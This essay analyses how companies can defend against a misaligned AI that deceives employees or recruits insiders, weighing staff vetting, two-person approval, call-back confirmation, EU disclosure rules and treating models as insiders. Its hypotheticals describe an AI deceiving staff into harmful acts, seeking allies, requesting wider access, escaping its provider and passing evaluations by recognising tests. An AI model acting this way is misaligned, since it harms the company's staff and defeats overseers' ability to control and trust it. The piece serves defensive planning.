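AI companies have recently become much more worried about their own staff. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports that former employees weren't surprised, because some staff had been raising security concerns since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. Researchers quoted in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) called for tighter limits on what employees can access.

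AI companies are hiring people to investigate insiders. *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (Huxiu, 2026) cites data from Revelio Labs showing 33 such openings at Anthropic in 2026, up from 14 the year before, and 22 at OpenAI, up from nine. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff can't enter. Anthropic says it vets staff strictly and monitors them for insider risk. It told investors that people had applied for jobs under false identities, and that states or competitors might pressure employees after they join.

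A US presidential memorandum from June 2026, NSPM-11, directs the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to work with willing AI companies to secure their most advanced models, which can include help with vetting. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* argues that companies should match the depth of the check to the harm a person could do. Most staff would need only a check of immigration status and official watch lists. People who use unreleased models would also face questions about their foreign contacts. The few who could copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or switch off its safeguards would go through something like the SEAD-4 process, with continuous checks afterwards.

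In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) propose a similar scheme for companies that need protection from the most capable foreign states. It has five tiers of sensitivity, and staff in the top tier are screened again every 13 months. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo calls for a national programme to reach that level of security, with personnel as one of its main areas. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, also tells companies in its *Issue Brief* on security to run programmes for detecting insider threats.

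These plans are mostly about spies, thieves and leakers. Their tiers would still help against a deceptive AI, because the few people who can copy a model's weights are also the people it would benefit most from fooling. But a company worried about deception would use the tiers to decide whose actions to review, as well as whose backgrounds.

The biggest gap is executives, who can approve things that no engineer could. Huxiu reports that security teams have no power to overrule them and that about 90% of companies ignore the risk of someone compromising their executives. That figure is probably a rough impression, but few security departments are likely to feel free to investigate the executives who set their budgets.

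### A company with 2,000 staff

A hypothetical company has 2,000 employees. Four of them would knowingly help a misaligned AI, and an AI could deceive another 200 into doing one harmful thing each. The company brings in strict vetting, which finds and removes three of the four.

Vetting reduced the AI's possible helpers from 204 to 201, or by about 1.5%. But if one ally has as much causal weight as 100 dupes, the original four allies counted for 400 and the 200 dupes for 200, or 600 in total. The remaining ally and 200 dupes count for 300, so vetting has halved the help they could give.

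Both results are correct, and which one matters depends on what the AI needs. If it needs someone who will hide evidence for years, losing three of its four potential allies is a serious setback. If it needs one approval from a particular team of 50 people, vetting makes much less difference. Vetting lowers the chance that the team includes an ally from about 10% to 2.5%, but the chance that it includes at least one person the AI could deceive stays above 99%.

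The 4, the 200 and the ratio of 100 to 1 are all invented. Surveys don't measure how many employees would knowingly help, and nobody has tested how many an AI could deceive into doing something harmful at work. The number of people deceived would probably also grow as AI systems became more persuasive, and vetting would not slow that growth.

### What vetting can do

The argument for vetting holds even if allies are rare, as long as a few of them could do great damage. That is plausible because an ally keeps helping when the AI's cover story fails.

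The case of Aldrich Ames shows why employers vet for loyalty and why the kind of check matters. Ames, a CIA officer who began selling secrets to Moscow in 1985, paid $540,000 in cash for a house on a salary of less than $70,000. A routine check of his finances could have exposed him years before his arrest in 1994, but he passed the two polygraph tests he took while spying.

Vetting would also catch some people who don't know they are helping an AI. An AI posing as a Russian officer would look for employees willing to spy for Russia, and ordinary vetting is designed to find them. Checks on debts would reduce the number of people an AI could bribe, whoever they thought was paying.

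Identity checks might even keep out the AI itself. An AI that can hold a video call under a false name could apply for remote jobs, as North Korean IT workers do, but it would have trouble passing a check that required showing a passport in person.

Vetting also makes recruitment more dangerous for the AI. If it asked employees in random order and half of those who refused reported it, it could expect about 200 reports before finding the first of the four allies. With only one ally left, it could expect about 500. An AI that chose its targets carefully would do much better, but it would still have fewer allies to find.

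### Loyal people pass

None of this protects the company from the 200. They have no secret sympathies or unexplained wealth, so an honest investigator would clear them. *Fixing Insider Threats in the AI Supply Chain*, a forum post, suggests watching employees for dissatisfaction, money trouble, bragging and odd working hours. Someone who believes she is doing routine maintenance for the company's AI would probably be content and work normal hours.

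Edward Snowden's case shows both ways that vetting can fail. He had passed his checks before he took secret documents from the NSA in 2013. According to a memo the NSA sent to Congress the next year, a colleague with a security clearance typed his password into Snowden's computer when Snowden asked him to, and Snowden captured it. The NSA accepted that the colleague hadn't known what Snowden intended. Snowden has denied tricking colleagues out of their passwords, but if the memo is right, one vetted employee was disloyal and another helped him without knowing it.

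Loyal employees might be easier for an AI to fool than disloyal ones. People who believe in their company's mission may also believe in its product, and someone who distrusts her employer might look more closely at what its AI asks her to do. But in *Not Pollyannas* (2010), Nancy Carter and Mark Weber found that people who trusted others more were better at spotting lies in job interviews. Nobody seems to have tested whether this holds for lies told by an AI.

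Martin and Mercer suggest that people may trust a reliable model more than one that often makes mistakes, so a long record of accuracy could help one very damaging lie go unnoticed. They also imagine an AI telling a systems manager that it can't do its work without wider access. The manager may have a spotless record and just want the work done.

Clearance could make this worse if colleagues stop questioning people who have it. Suppose staff in the company of 2,000 check each other's work less after the vetting, so each deceived employee does one and a half times as much harm. The deceived employees then count for 300 instead of 200, and vetting cuts the total by a third rather than a half. Vetting would still help, but a manager who announces that everyone on a team has passed should expect some of them to relax.

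### What suspicion costs

Even a fairly accurate check will mostly flag innocent people when the guilty are this rare. If it catches three of the AI's four potential allies at the company and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, it will flag about 103 people, 100 of them innocent. The company could investigate all of them before dismissing anyone, but the innocent would still spend months under suspicion.

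Foreign staff are likely to bear much of the burden of loyalty vetting. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give foreigners access to two of its models, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it suspended access worldwide and shut out its own foreign employees. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June. A researcher with job offers in several countries could reasonably consider that episode when choosing where to work.

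The law also limits what companies can find out. California requires an employer who buys an investigative report on an applicant to disclose the inquiry, get written permission and let the applicant request a copy. A specialist in economic espionage told the US Senate that this can prevent checks for foreign influence, because the company wouldn't want a suspected spy to read the report. But an innocent applicant might reasonably want to correct a mistake in it.

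Suspicion could do the most damage if it discouraged people from reporting problems with an AI. In October 2026, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026), OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for a "breach of trust" after they accused it of putting corporate interests before safety. Huxiu connects the dismissals to an investigation into leaks. Whatever the three had done, an employee with doubts about a model might conclude that speaking up could look disloyal, and the company would then hear less from the people who were hardest to fool.

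### Second approvers and phone calls

Some protections don't require anyone to guess who is loyal. A company could require two people to approve any transfer of model weights, change to monitoring or large payment. After Snowden's disclosures, the NSA's director said the agency would introduce a two-person rule for its system administrators.

Requiring a second approver hinders allies as well as dupes. If the company chose that approver at random, an ally would have only about a 0.15% chance of getting one of the other three allies. Otherwise the ally would have to deceive an honest colleague, so the plan would still need an unknowing helper.

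The table compares vetting to requiring a second approver in the company of 2,000. It assumes that vetting removes three of the four allies, and that the second approver prevents 80% of the harm dupes would do and half of the harm allies would do.

| Dupes that one ally counts for | Harm prevented by vetting | By a second approver | By both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 12.5% | 75% | 81% |
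| 100 | 50% | 60% | 85% |
| 1,000 | 71% | 51% | 87% |

On these assumptions, vetting prevents more harm than a second approver only if one ally does more harm than 160 dupes. The 80% is a guess, and an approver who signs 50 requests a day might stop far fewer. The table also shows why a company would want both, since each catches much of what the other misses.

A second approver adds little protection if both people rely on the same source. Suppose each would wrongly approve a harmful request 30% of the time. If they judge it independently, both will approve it 9% of the time. If the second person simply follows the first half the time, the figure rises to almost 20%. If both asked the same AI for a summary and believed it, the figure would be close to 30%. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the majority of a ten-member committee still made the wrong choice.

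Confirming a request through another channel solves part of this problem. The finance worker at Arup who trusted a fake video call could have phoned the chief financial officer on a number he already had. In 2024 a Ferrari executive got a call from someone who sounded like the chief executive and wanted help with a secret deal. The executive asked which book the chief executive had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up.

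Neither the phone call nor the question required anyone to suspect an AI. But the employee does need an independent way to reach the person making the request, and that may become harder. In a company whose AI agents answer the phones, write the emails and manage the calendars, the only reliable way to check might be in person. Confirmation also can't help when the request is real. A chief financial officer will confirm a payment that a misaligned AI has persuaded him to make.

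### Telling people they are dealing with an AI

The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that since 2 August 2026, EU law has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that users know they are dealing with an AI. The notice must come at the start of the first interaction. A breach can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. Providers outside the EU must also comply if people use their systems' output in the EU.

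The rule covers AI agents that write to strangers. Lawyers at the firm Stibbe explain in Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series* that an agent must identify itself wherever its provider could reasonably foresee contact with a person, including by email. Under the Commission's non-binding guidelines, an agent must also say on whose behalf it is acting, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

If the client obeyed these rules, the contractor would learn that an AI was behind the request and would have a name to check. That could lead him to ask more questions, since people in the experiment with cooperative games trusted a bot less when they knew it was a bot.

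The rule doesn't cover certain systems that the law authorises for fighting crime, and providers needn't give notice when it is obvious that people are dealing with an AI, or when a human acts as an intermediary between them and the AI. According to Stibbe's lawyers, the human has to assess what the AI suggests and make a real decision, so copying and pasting its messages isn't enough. But an honest manager who considered an AI's proposal, agreed with it and wrote to the contractor herself would satisfy the exception. The contractor would never hear about the AI, which might already have deceived the manager.

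The bigger weakness is that the law applies to providers, who can train a model to disclose what it is but can't guarantee that it always will. An AI that had escaped its provider's control would have no reason to comply. Disclosure by honest systems might even help it. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that putting warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe false ones without warnings. People who get used to AI agents announcing themselves may similarly assume that a client who doesn't is human.

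Disclosure would help least inside a company, where a misaligned AI could identify itself truthfully as the assistant that everyone already uses.

### How information can turn a dupe into a witness

A dupe who learns the truth no longer has a reason to help, and he may become a useful witness. A duped contractor has the lease, the emails, the payment records and perhaps a copy of the software, and once he knows what he was part of, he has good reason to hand them over. A committed ally with the same records already knows what they show and would be more likely to delete them. She might change her mind only if the records showed that the AI had lied to her too.

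The information quickly loses value if it is delayed. If the 200 dupes in the company of 2,000 acted at a steady rate over a year, they would commit about four harmful acts in the first week and 44 in the first 81 days, which is how long the Philadelphia police waited to hear about Claude's false tip. A warning on day 7 could therefore prevent up to 40 more acts than a warning on day 81.

A quick warning to all 2,000 staff would also reach the four allies. If the company first told 20 randomly chosen people, there would be only about a 4% chance that any of them was an ally. Those 20 could help secure the logs and restrict the AI's access, and the company could warn everyone else a few hours later. It would have to arrange this somewhere the AI couldn't read, which rules out email in many offices. But waiting weeks for certainty would let loyal people do more harm.

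The warning also has to describe what people should look for. Telling staff that an AI "may have behaved unexpectedly" gives them little to act on. If they were told that it had been asking administrators to delete certain files, anyone who had received such a request would recognise it.

### Easy reporting

Even if a second approver stops 80% of deceptive requests, an AI that approaches 20 employees in turn has about a 99% chance of getting at least one request through (1 − 0.8^20). If one report is enough to end the campaign, that chance falls to about 33% when staff report half of the failed attempts, and to about 22% when they report 90%.

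For people to report that an AI has deceived them, reporting must take very little effort and they must feel safe doing it. Someone who has already approved a bad request may fear losing her job, and an AI could use that fear to keep her quiet. A company could promise not to punish anyone who promptly reports having been deceived. The promise might occasionally protect someone who knowingly helped the AI and claimed to have been deceived, so investigators would still have to check her story, but the company would hear from many more people.

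SB 53, a law California passed in 2025, requires large AI developers to give employees who assess or manage major safety risks an anonymous channel for reporting serious dangers. It does not cover an accounts clerk who notices a strange invoice or a contractor who rents out servers, though either might see something the safety team would not.

The people who receive the reports also need the power to act on them. Former OpenAI employees say that staff warned about its security for years before anyone found the recording device. A company could measure how long it takes to answer a report, and have someone outside the management chain review those it rejects. If an AI sorts the reports, someone should check what it leaves out.

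### Treating the AI as the insider

These measures all apply to the people around the AI. Apollo Research and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, both propose applying insider controls to the AI itself. Apollo notes that most US insider-threat rules refer to "a person" or to "personnel", although AI models now run on classified military networks and more than 1.3 million people have used the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. It recommends that the government test models under realistic conditions before giving them access, monitor them continuously afterwards, and decide in advance what conduct would lead it to revoke a model's access.

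In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Nadella (2026) assumes that any capable actor inside an organisation can make mistakes or fall under someone else's control. He wants companies to limit what each model can do and keep records that it can't alter. No model should be the only check on its own work, and an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task. He writes that the most trustworthy system will be the one that "enables us to trust the model the least". Microsoft would profit from this advice because it sells security and cloud software, but that isn't a reason to think the advice is wrong.

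Limiting an AI's access has a large advantage over vetting people, because it puts the suspicion on the AI, whose goals are the ones in doubt. It works the same way whether the AI's helpers are allies, accomplices or dupes. It also spares 2,000 employees from having to prove their loyalty because of something the AI might do.

Vetting an AI is even harder than vetting a person. Martin and Mercer match each check on a job applicant with a rough equivalent for a model, such as reviewing its training data instead of a criminal record. A model that can recognise a test could pass these checks as Ames passed his polygraphs. The controls that apply after a model gets access therefore matter more than the checks before, but people still operate those controls. An administrator can raise a model's permissions, and an executive can lift restrictions that seem to be slowing the company down. A misaligned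 AI under such controls would have more reason to deceive the people who could lift them, so changes to its permissions need a second approver who hasn't relied on the AI's account.

An insider programme also covers only the AI systems that an organisation knows it is using. The contractor knows his client only by email, and none of his company's policies would classify it as an insider. He would do better to look up the trading firm's phone number himself and ask to speak to the manager who had been writing to him.
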